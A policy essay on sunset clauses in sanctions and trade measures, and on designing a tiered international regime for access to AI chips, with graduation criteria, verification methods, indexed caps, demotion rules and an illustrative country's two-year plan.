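Anti-dumping duties, national emergencies and EU sanctions all lapse if nobody acts, but they have rarely lapsed when someone influential wanted them to continue. The effect of a sunset clause depends on how much work renewal takes. A president renews a national emergency with a short notice that officials can copy from the previous year. Renewing an American anti-dumping duty requires a company to come forward and two agencies to reach a finding, and a quarter of the duties in Moore's sample lapsed because no company came forward.

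Whether a restriction ends depends partly on who benefits from it and whether they are organised. A handful of steel producers may gain a lot from a duty on nails, while builders and their customers each lose a little and have less reason to hire a lawyer. The balance can change when domestic companies have a stake in foreign production. Rich countries have been more likely to remove duties on imports that contain more of their own firms' parts and materials. When a restriction targets a foreign state, the officials who imposed it often also prepare its renewal, so renewal may not show that anyone else still wants it.

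The burden of proof can shift during a review. Article 11.3 places it on the importing country, which must find that dumping and injury are likely. Commerce's bulletin in effect shifts it to the exporter, who must show unusual facts to overcome a presumption. The FATF's grey-list procedure puts the burden on the listed country from the start, but it also specifies what the country must prove, such as the completion of ten agreed tasks. The exporter's burden is harder to meet because an exporter cannot prove what it will do in a market without duties.

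An independent reviewer seems to help end restrictions, though the evidence is mixed. In Moore's sample, the USITC ended 59 contested duties and Commerce ended none, but part of that gap may exist because the two agencies answer different questions. The USITC is still independent, yet it now continues nearly every duty it reviews. If the test is only whether harm is "likely", even neutral commissioners will often have to find that it is.

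A fixed maximum avoids these difficulties because the restriction cannot be renewed beyond it, but a government can still propose a stricter measure under a different legal basis. WTO rules limit most safeguards against import surges to eight years in all. The EU imposed a steel safeguard in July 2018 and extended it to the full eight years, so it had to end in July 2026. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a replacement, on a different legal basis, that would cut the duty-free quotas by 47% and double the duty on imports above them to 50%.

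### When useful restrictions lapse

Sunset terms can also hurt the people a restriction protects, because they give its opponents a regular chance to remove it or to demand concessions for leaving it in place. Non-nuclear states faced a version of this problem in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's time limit gave them leverage but also put the treaty at risk.

Hungary used the renewal dates of the EU's sanctions on Russia to bargain. In January 2025 it held up the renewal of the economic sanctions until it received assurances about energy supplies. In March the EU dropped several people from its separate list of sanctioned individuals so that Hungary would agree to renew the rest. Neither concession had much to do with whether the sanctions were working.

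Until 12 December 2025, one member state could have released about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU by refusing a six-monthly renewal. That day, the EU used its emergency economic powers to ban the assets' return. The ban needed only a qualified majority, so it passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. It has no six-month expiry and is meant to last until Russia has ended the war and compensated Ukraine, and returning the money would no longer threaten the EU's economy.

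Supporters of the new voting rule could reasonably say that one government should not be able to give away so much leverage over Russia. Hungary could reply that the other member states changed the rule because they might lose under the old one. Both arguments have merit, and the second matters to any state deciding whether to trust a promise that a restriction will expire. Most of the EU's other sanctions on Russia still need unanimous renewal.

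A single veto at the Security Council has ended restrictions. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of UN sanctions on people accused of obstructing peace in Mali, and the sanctions expired the next day. Mali's military government had asked for them to end, but 13 of the Council's 15 members had voted to keep them.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored UN sanctions on North Korea and reported violations to the Security Council since 2009. The panel had to be renewed every year, so its work stopped at the end of April. The sanctions have no end date, so Russia could not lift them alone, and they remained in force. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement for the panel outside the UN.

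## What should a state have to show to earn fuller access to compute?

A state should have to show that it knows where its controlled chips are and who uses them, that its data centres protect them well, and that outsiders can check all of this. A country on the FATF's grey list gets an agreed plan of tasks, whereas proposals for governing compute are mostly more precise about chips than about what a government must do to get more of them.

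### How states would join under existing proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closest to proposing a graduation path. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safeguards for developing advanced AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could ask to be reassessed, but Belfield says only that members "can reassess", so they would have no duty to. The safeguards do not exist yet. Belfield expects critics to compare the agreement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and call it unfair. The comparison is only partly right, because a state could gain fuller access by changing its conduct.

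The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. A country that joined could keep using its chips under supervision. But the United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council. Other states, such as Singapore, would have to negotiate for a seat with whatever leverage they had, and meeting every safeguard would bring them no closer to one.

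Other proposals focus on buyers or allies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a new body that would develop classes of buyer and decide how many chips each could receive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the option of refusing chips by default to countries that are not close US allies, but says this may not be politically feasible. That test is fairly clear, but a state could not meet it by reforming its customs system. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose licences that identify each chip, its recipient and any planned transfer.

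The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a slate of chip restrictions for that bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act would produce much of the evidence that a graduation path needs, but it would place no duties on the governments of the countries that receive the chips.

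### Six criteria and four tests

A good criterion addresses a real risk, such as diversion, theft or misuse by remote customers. It is also measurable by outsiders, achievable within a few years by a willing government, and hard to fake. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Criterion | Relevance to risk | Measurability | Attainability | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control law and enforcement | High for enforcement, lower for law alone | Medium | Medium | Low for law, medium for enforcement |
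| Chip register and location checks | High | High | High, if chip makers help | Medium |
| Data-centre and model-weight security | High | Medium | Low against hostile states, higher against criminals | Medium |
| Customer checks for remote access | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Inspection rights | High, because other evidence depends on them | High | Medium | High if visits are unannounced |
| Incident reporting | Medium | Medium | High | Low without outside evidence |

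A state should have to show that lying about a chip's destination is an offence under its own law, and how many requests to trace chips it answers within, say, 30 days. Conviction counts are easier to inflate with small cases. In 2025 Washington's unwritten test was whether a partner's re-export controls and enforcement mirrored its own, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. That is a poor criterion, because a state can help with enforcement without copying American law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its police and customs opened an inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers, as Tham reports. Four months later it let American officials inspect the cloud company Megaspeed on site.

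**Chip register and location checks.** Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten kinds of check in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They consider document checks weak because companies can forge papers. One check they rate highly is a random return request, which gives a chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This need not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already swap out faulty chips.

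Another highly rated method is to time a chip's reply to a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in southern China. A slow reply proves little, because the signal may have taken a roundabout route. The method also cannot find a chip switched off in a warehouse, and an attacker who took over the server could fake the result.

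In March 2026, the American semiconductor industry's trade association called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. A basic check therefore looks feasible, though it may not defeat a well-funded smuggler. A state can make its data centres enrol their chips but cannot write Nvidia's software, so an assessor should score the state only on enrolment.

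**Security.** Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. In 2024 no company met level three, which should stop most cybercrime groups. Requiring level five from Malaysia would demand more than leading American developers had managed at that time. The required level should rise with the number of chips and the value of the models stored beside them, and hired attackers should test the defences.

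A state should have to show that its data centres check their customers, because a data centre can keep all its chips on site and still rent them to a barred customer. Under the November 2026 chip rule, operators must check whether customers are directly or indirectly owned by companies in arms-embargoed countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's licensing threshold applies across linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting its work among them. A state could adopt the same test and have auditors pose as suspicious customers. It would also need to repeat the checks, because a company can change owners after it signs a contract.

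**Inspection rights.** American prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, while the real machines were in China. Inspectors therefore need to switch on a sample of chips and check their built-in cryptographic identities. They also need to arrive with little warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March committee text refers to "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. Rehman has no legal training, but is right about this practical problem. Inspectors should also be able to visit undeclared sites, since the IAEA's focus on declared facilities helped Iraq hide a nuclear-weapons programme in the 1980s.

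An assessor can judge a government's incident reporting by taking the incidents that suppliers, journalists or inspectors discovered and working out what share the government had already reported. Counting reported incidents instead would penalise governments that report honestly.

### Alliances, regime type and human rights

An audit shows how a state behaves now, but the government could later expel the inspectors and seize the data centres. Supporters of an alignment test can argue that alliances are the best available evidence of what a government would do in a crisis. But the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its 2025 rule that some risk remains even with an approved buyer in an allied country with strong controls. India and Switzerland could pass an alignment test only by changing their foreign policies, and CSIS warned that states would resent a top tier that never seemed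 within reach. It would be fairer to ask for specific promises, such as not letting embargoed countries' armed forces use the chips, and to deliver chips in stages so that a broken promise does less damage.

A tiered regime can test whether auditors can publish their findings and whether companies can challenge government orders in court, and it need not grade a country's whole political system to do so. These two protections matter because a government without independent courts or a free press can commandeer a data centre and conceal the seizure, which makes a good audit less reassuring. The case for judging the whole system is weaker, because a democracy with weak customs may leak more chips than an efficient autocracy, and few rulers would risk losing power in exchange for chips.

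Human rights are harder to leave out of the criteria. Since 2022, the United States has cited mass surveillance as a reason for chip controls, and criteria about diversion would miss a police force that uses AI to monitor dissidents while every chip stays at its registered address. But a general human-rights score would give a supplier grounds to refuse almost anyone it disliked, and some favoured states might fail it too. A ban on specified uses, with separate licences for police and intelligence agencies, is probably the best compromise. It would still be difficult to enforce. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to checks that compare a customer's declared use of chips with its line of business.

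### Gathering and scoring the evidence

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to detect diversion through third countries, but don't themselves provide a way to detect it. An assessor could compare suppliers' shipping records with the state's register, then check a random sample of chips in person.

The sample need not be large. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, a random sample of *n* will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about

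1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 2% of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the country has 10,000 chips or a million. The sample cannot include chips that were never registered, which is why the suppliers' records matter for checking that the register is complete.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American officials, exporters or accredited private auditors could do the checking, although no accreditation scheme exists yet. Private auditors would relieve an overstretched agency, but an auditor that depends on a data centre for repeat business may be reluctant to fail it. The regime could collect the fees and assign auditors at random.

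An average score can hide a serious failure. A state that scored 95 on five criteria and 20 on its chip register would average 82.5, even though nobody would know where its chips were. The pass mark should therefore include a minimum for each criterion as well as an average.

### Who should decide?

If states were promoted automatically after passing an independent assessor's review, governments could be fairly confident that reform would earn them fuller access. The process would still be political, because members would fight harder over the criteria and the choice of assessor. The assessor might also lack secret intelligence that a supplier could not safely share.

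A council could instead decide by qualified majority and give written reasons. Majority voting would prevent a single neighbour from holding up a candidate, as Bulgaria held up North Macedonia in the EU. A rejected state would also know from the written reasons what to fix.

Giving the supplier a veto is closest to current practice. Scher and colleagues would give each member of their governing council a veto over the technical body. A supplier veto protects the supplier from other people's mistakes, but like the EU's vetoes, it weakens the incentive to reform.

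A qualified majority seems the best of these options if the supplier can still stop sales to a particular buyer. The supplier would have to show its evidence to the assessor in confidence. The power to stop individual sales is enough for most cases that rest on secret intelligence, which is more likely to concern a company or a port than a whole country.

### Why would a supplier bind itself?

The United States would give up bargaining power by accepting such a system. It counted Emirati investment among its reasons for promoting the Emirates, and a checklist about chip security would exclude such investment.

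In return for granting fuller access, the United States would get enforcement help that it cannot easily provide for itself. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would be too little for the agency. Host governments can search warehouses and company records that American officials may never see. The United States also has a commercial reason to grant access. CSIS suggested that middle-tier countries might together develop a modest AI supply chain of their own, without turning to China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that chip makers would rather meet one international standard than several national ones.

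None of this is decisive while buyers have few alternatives. Singapore offered to facilitate checks although Washington had promised nothing in return. But a threat may work better for securing one inspection than for getting a government to fund a chip register every year.

A later US administration may also break the promise. The United States could discourage this by making the promise jointly with Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which control other essential parts of the chip supply chain. Breaking it would then damage relations with them as well as with the candidate.

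### States that cannot afford to comply

Location checks are fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a server network, which chip makers would run. Trained inspectors and secure buildings would probably burden a poor country more.

A small levy on chips could help pay for compliance. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, so a 0.5% levy on that many would raise $6.25 million. The money should go to the extra costs that compliance creates, as the Multilateral Fund's money does under the ozone treaty. MIRI's draft treaty instead has the council's members, initially the United States and China, pay for the coalition's regular budget.

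A country with a few hundred chips may not need a full inspection system. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres. Several poor countries could share one secure centre and use it remotely. That would spare them most of the expense. But the host country could cut them off in a dispute, so they would need a guarantee of access.

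### An illustration: Arlenia's two-year plan

Arlenia is an invented country, and its scores and pass marks are illustrative. Its cap is 50,000 H100-equivalents, close to the basic cap in the 2025 American rule. It has 40,000 H100s, and its companies want another 30,000. Promotion removes the cap and requires an average score of at least 80, with no score below 75. Interim access requires an average of at least 70, with no score below 60.

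| Criterion | Start | Month 9 | Month 15 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and enforcement | 45 | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| Chip register and location | 30 | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Security | 50 | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| Customer checks | 40 | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Inspection rights | 60 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Incident reporting | 35 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 43.3 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 83.3 |

Arlenia agrees to pass a law against false declarations and open its chip register by month 6. The first chip count is due in month 9, customer checks must cover all large data centres by month 12, and hired attackers will test security in month 18.

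At the first count, auditors choose 150 chips at random. Arlenia has five days to produce or account for every one, and it fails because it cannot find six. That 4% loss suggests about 1,600 chips are missing nationwide, though the true number could plausibly be from 600 to 3,400.

The government then counts every chip and finds 1,640 out of place. Of these, 1,220 had moved to other data centres in Arlenia without anyone updating the register, and 300 had gone back to the manufacturer as faulty. A reseller had smuggled the other 120 abroad. Arlenia reports the smuggling within a week, prosecutes the reseller, and changes the law so that a chip sale is not valid until it is recorded in the register. The assessor gives Arlenia credit for reporting promptly.

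In month 14 the auditors check 300 chips and find them all, so they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the registered chips are missing. Arlenia meets the interim standard in month 15, and its cap rises to 75,000 H100-equivalents. The extra chips arrive in batches of 5,000, and only at data centres that have passed a security check. Each batch must pass a location check before the next one ships, because the supplier can stop a delivery much more easily than it can recover chips already installed. By CSIS's conversion, the additional 25,000 H100-equivalents amount to only about 6,600 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips.

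By month 24 Arlenia meets the full standard, though its security score is exactly at the minimum. Eight of the council's ten members vote to promote it. The supplier votes against, citing intelligence about one Arlenian cloud company. Seven votes are enough, so Arlenia moves up, but the supplier can still refuse to sell to that company if the assessor accepts its evidence. If the supplier had a veto, Arlenia would have stayed under its cap of 75,000 despite the same two years of work.

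## How should time limits, reviews and demotion be written into a compute regime?

A compute regime should set separate time limits for the tier system, the thresholds that define the tiers, and each state's placement, because they go out of date at different speeds. A customs service may take years to change much, but a cap of 50,000 chips can lose most of its value while a country like Arlenia is still completing its two-year plan.

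### What happens to a fixed cap

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard the research institute updated in November, puts growth in the compute used for frontier training at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fixed cap falls after three years to 1/(5 × 5 × 5), or 1/125, of its original size relative to the frontier. If growth were fourfold a year, the cap would fall to 1/64.

The 1/125 figure is too severe for a cap that counts chips, because some of the growth comes from longer training runs, and a capped country can run its chips for longer too. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Excluding this, growth is 5/1.4, or about 3.6 times a year, and the cap falls to 1/46 instead.

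Better algorithms and training data work in the other direction by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found efficiency improving roughly two to six times a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is ten times a year, with an 80% range from two to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates. Even at three times a year, 50,000 chips could do the work of 1.35 million after three years.

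A capped country may gain less than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress depends on scale. In its experiments, the Transformer design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These training runs were tiny, so the pattern may not hold at the sizes that matter here.

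A country under a fixed cap therefore falls further behind the frontier, even though it can train more capable models every year. CSIS describes the aim of the 2025 American rule as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind, and a fixed cap would have widened that gap without anyone deciding to. If the aim is instead to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, a fixed cap becomes less effective each year.

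The table starts with a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes that each year frontier clusters grow 3.6-fold, world chip sales grow 2.5-fold (Epoch AI's figure), and training becomes three times as efficient.

| Type of cap | H100-equivalents allowed after three years | Size relative to frontier clusters | Training power, counting better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50,000 | 1/46 | 27 times the original |
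| Indexed to frontier clusters | 2.3 million | Unchanged | 1,230 times |
| Indexed to world chip sales | 780,000 | About 1/3 | 420 times |
| Tied to capability | 1,850 | 1/1,230 | Unchanged |

A cap tied to capability stays below the compute needed to train a model with a listed dangerous capability, and falls as that amount falls. It fits the security argument best, but few governments would agree to it. A country at its cap would have to switch off 96% of its chips within three years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it could keep only 50 chips.

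Capability is also hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale, found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year for a fixed training budget. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the shared data but thinks perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which it leaves out.

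An index also needs reliable figures, and even the amount of compute used to train frontier models is in dispute. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, put leading models at about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both could be right, because Anthropic's largest models may have used more, as a commenter replying to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong pointed out.

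Chip sales are easier to check than training runs, since a few suppliers make most of the chips and the regime would need their shipping records anyway. Measured sales are also safer than a yearly increase fixed in advance, because growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which lengthening them stops being worthwhile.

The best compromise is probably to index caps to chip sales and to use capability tests only to delay an increase. Indexed caps would be more generous for running AI agents than they look, because capacity for that work grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

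### How long each time limit should be

A short term for the tier system would let everyone reconsider it while the technology is changing. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's figures, so a two-year system would expire as the first data centres started under it opened. A permanent system might outlive its purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A six-year term would cover about four years of operation after construction.

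If the members cannot agree to renew the tiers, the country caps should end, so that lower-tier states have reason to believe the time limit, but inspections of delivered chips should continue. In a council of ten that needs seven votes to renew, this rule would let four members threaten to end the system to win unrelated favours, as Hungary did with EU sanctions. The supplier could also let the tiers lapse and impose its own licences, with no path out of them.

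**Thresholds.** A fixed cap loses almost three-quarters of its size relative to frontier clusters in a single year, which is a strong argument for changing caps annually. Longer intervals would make it easier for companies to plan their purchases and would reduce lobbying, which every review invites. Sacks attacked a proposal to apply safety rules from 10^25 operations, saying it would burden smaller developers. Automatic indexing avoids most of these problems because caps change every year and the council votes only when it wants a different figure. If caps stayed fixed by default, the supplier could tighten them by stalling. With indexing, chip makers and lower-tier states gain from stalling, even when there is a good reason to slow down.

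The regime may also require states to report large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, but a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. A threshold set relative to the largest run keeps the workload steady, but it could miss a small model that better algorithms have made dangerous.

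Frequent reviews reward reform quickly, but they are expensive and make investors in upper-tier countries nervous. With 120 states in the lower tier, annual reviews would mean ten assessments a month. A review every two years would halve that, and a state that thought it was ready could ask for an earlier one.

If a state passes its review and the council never votes, the state should move up. A state in the upper tier should stay there unless the council votes to demote it. The assessor should also make surprise checks between reviews. A hostile member could prevent reviews from finishing by keeping the assessor short of money. Syria and Yemen have waited twelve years for a visit from the FATF, which shows why a state should get some relief when a delay is not its fault.

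### Why promotion is hard to undo

A country demoted from the upper tier keeps its chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 50,000 of them running at 40% of full speed would take 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used. A government with the right staff and data could therefore train a capable model during a 90-day notice period and then copy it like any other file.

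American law still applies to chips after delivery. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule covers later resales and changes of use, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. The rule makes misuse illegal but doesn't disable the chip.

Under probation, a promoted state faces extra checks and easier demotion for the first few years. Probation takes few resources and gives the government a reason to behave well while it is being watched, but it recovers nothing if the government cheats. It may also cause resentment, as the EU's proposed 15-year safeguard clause could.

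Staged deliveries limit how many chips a country has received by the time a breach is found. If a country is due 30,000 chips in batches of 5,000 and inspectors find a serious breach after the second batch, the supplier still holds 20,000. But CSIS points out that data centres usually depend on borrowed money and need customers quickly, so half-empty buildings could ruin an honest operator.

Suppliers keep some power after delivery because operators need software updates, spare parts and technical support. Withdrawing that support takes effect slowly, because old software keeps running. Renting out compute from a data centre abroad is much easier to reverse, since the owner can close the account the same day, although the customer keeps any model it has already downloaded.

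A technical lock could disable chips that are already installed, for example by requiring a new digital licence every 90 days. But whoever controlled the licences could shut down a country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, and a hacker who stole the keys could do the same. Few governments would accept such a lock from a foreign supplier. A lock seems reasonable for the largest training clusters, if the supplier and an independent body must both agree to use it. For ordinary data centres, staged deliveries are the better safeguard.

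### Moving a state down

The November 2026 rule is an example of demotion without a procedure. It took effect three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security made it public, and comments were to come afterward. It allowed a conditional 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. The risk of stockpiling justifies stopping deliveries quickly, but the decision about a country's tier can take longer.

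A fair procedure would therefore separate an emergency suspension from demotion. A suspension stops new chip deliveries for a short time while inspectors find out what happened. It needs an expiry date, because otherwise the supplier could use it as a demotion without having to prove anything. It should lapse on that date without a vote.

Demotion should start with a written notice that names the criterion the state has failed and describes the evidence. If the evidence is secret, the state should get a summary detailed enough to respond to. The state should then have time to fix the failure, unless the government itself took part in any diversion. An appeal panel should check whether the evidence supports the finding and whether the council followed the rules. The panel should not replace the council's judgement of how much risk is acceptable, because members would then ignore the panel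 in the most important cases.

### Model clauses

These clauses assume a council of ten and an independent assessor, as in Arlenia's case. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The tiers end after six years unless seven council members vote to renew them. If the vote fails, country caps end a year later. Registration and inspection of delivered chips continue.
2. Every January, each cap rises in proportion to the previous year's growth in the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide. Seven members can choose a different figure. If sales data are missing, the last increase applies again.
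3. If the assessor finds that a country within its cap could train a model with a listed dangerous ability, the next increase waits six months. It then takes effect unless seven members vote to stop it.
4. The assessor reviews each state every two years, or within six months of a request from a lower-tier state. If the assessor is late through no fault of the state, the state's cap rises by a quarter until the review is finished.
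5. A state that passes its review moves up if seven members agree. If the council does not vote within 60 days, the state moves up anyway. Members who vote against must publish their reasons.
6. For two years after promotion, chips arrive in batches no larger than a tenth of the lower-tier cap. No batch leaves until the assessor has accounted for the earlier ones.
7. Before demotion, the state receives written reasons and has 30 days to reply and 180 days to correct the failure. Demotion takes seven votes. If the government took part in the diversion, the council can vote after 30 days.
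8. The assessor can stop deliveries at once on evidence that more than 1% of a state's chips are missing or are serving a barred user. The suspension ends after 60 days unless seven members extend it, once, for up to 120 days. The same evidence cannot justify a second suspension.
9. A state can appeal to three judges from uninvolved countries. They decide within 20 days on a suspension and 90 days on a demotion, which stays in force until they rule.

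Suppose a review deadlocks because six members, alarmed by new models, want to freeze the caps, four want the normal increase, and a freeze needs seven votes. A cap of 50,000 then rises to 125,000 if chip sales have grown 2.5 times. If caps were fixed by default, the four would lose instead. Clause 3 gives the majority six months to find a seventh vote, but only if the assessor confirms the danger.

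The supplier can still get around the result, because a cap limits sales but doesn't oblige anyone to sell. The clauses are also weak if the six want to renew the whole system and the four refuse, because the tiers then end and the supplier may bring in harsher national rules. That prospect gives lower-tier states and their supporters more reason to compromise during the final year than it gives the supplier.

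Suppose inspectors discover that 9,000 of a newly promoted state's 90,000 chips have been diverted and replaced with dummies carrying copied serial numbers. The assessor stops deliveries that day. After 60 days, only six members vote to extend the suspension, because the other four do business in that state, and it lapses. Clause 6 still blocks the next batch until the assessor can account for the missing chips. Three years after promotion, that block would no longer apply, and four votes against an extension could reopen deliveries. The supplier would then have to rely on its right to refuse particular buyers.

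A suspension caused by a false alarm should end sooner. Arlenia's first count would have justified a suspension, although smugglers had taken only 0.3% of its chips. Once the government had shown that the loss was this small, the judges could end the suspension within 20 days of an appeal.

In the real diversion, the 9,000 chips would need about 11 months at 40% of full speed to perform 10^26 operations, and demoting the state would not stop them. The 81,000 chips still in the country could do it in 36 days, within the 180 days allowed for correction. Inspectors would have to watch the data centres holding those 81,000 chips for all 180 days, even if the government turned out to be innocent.
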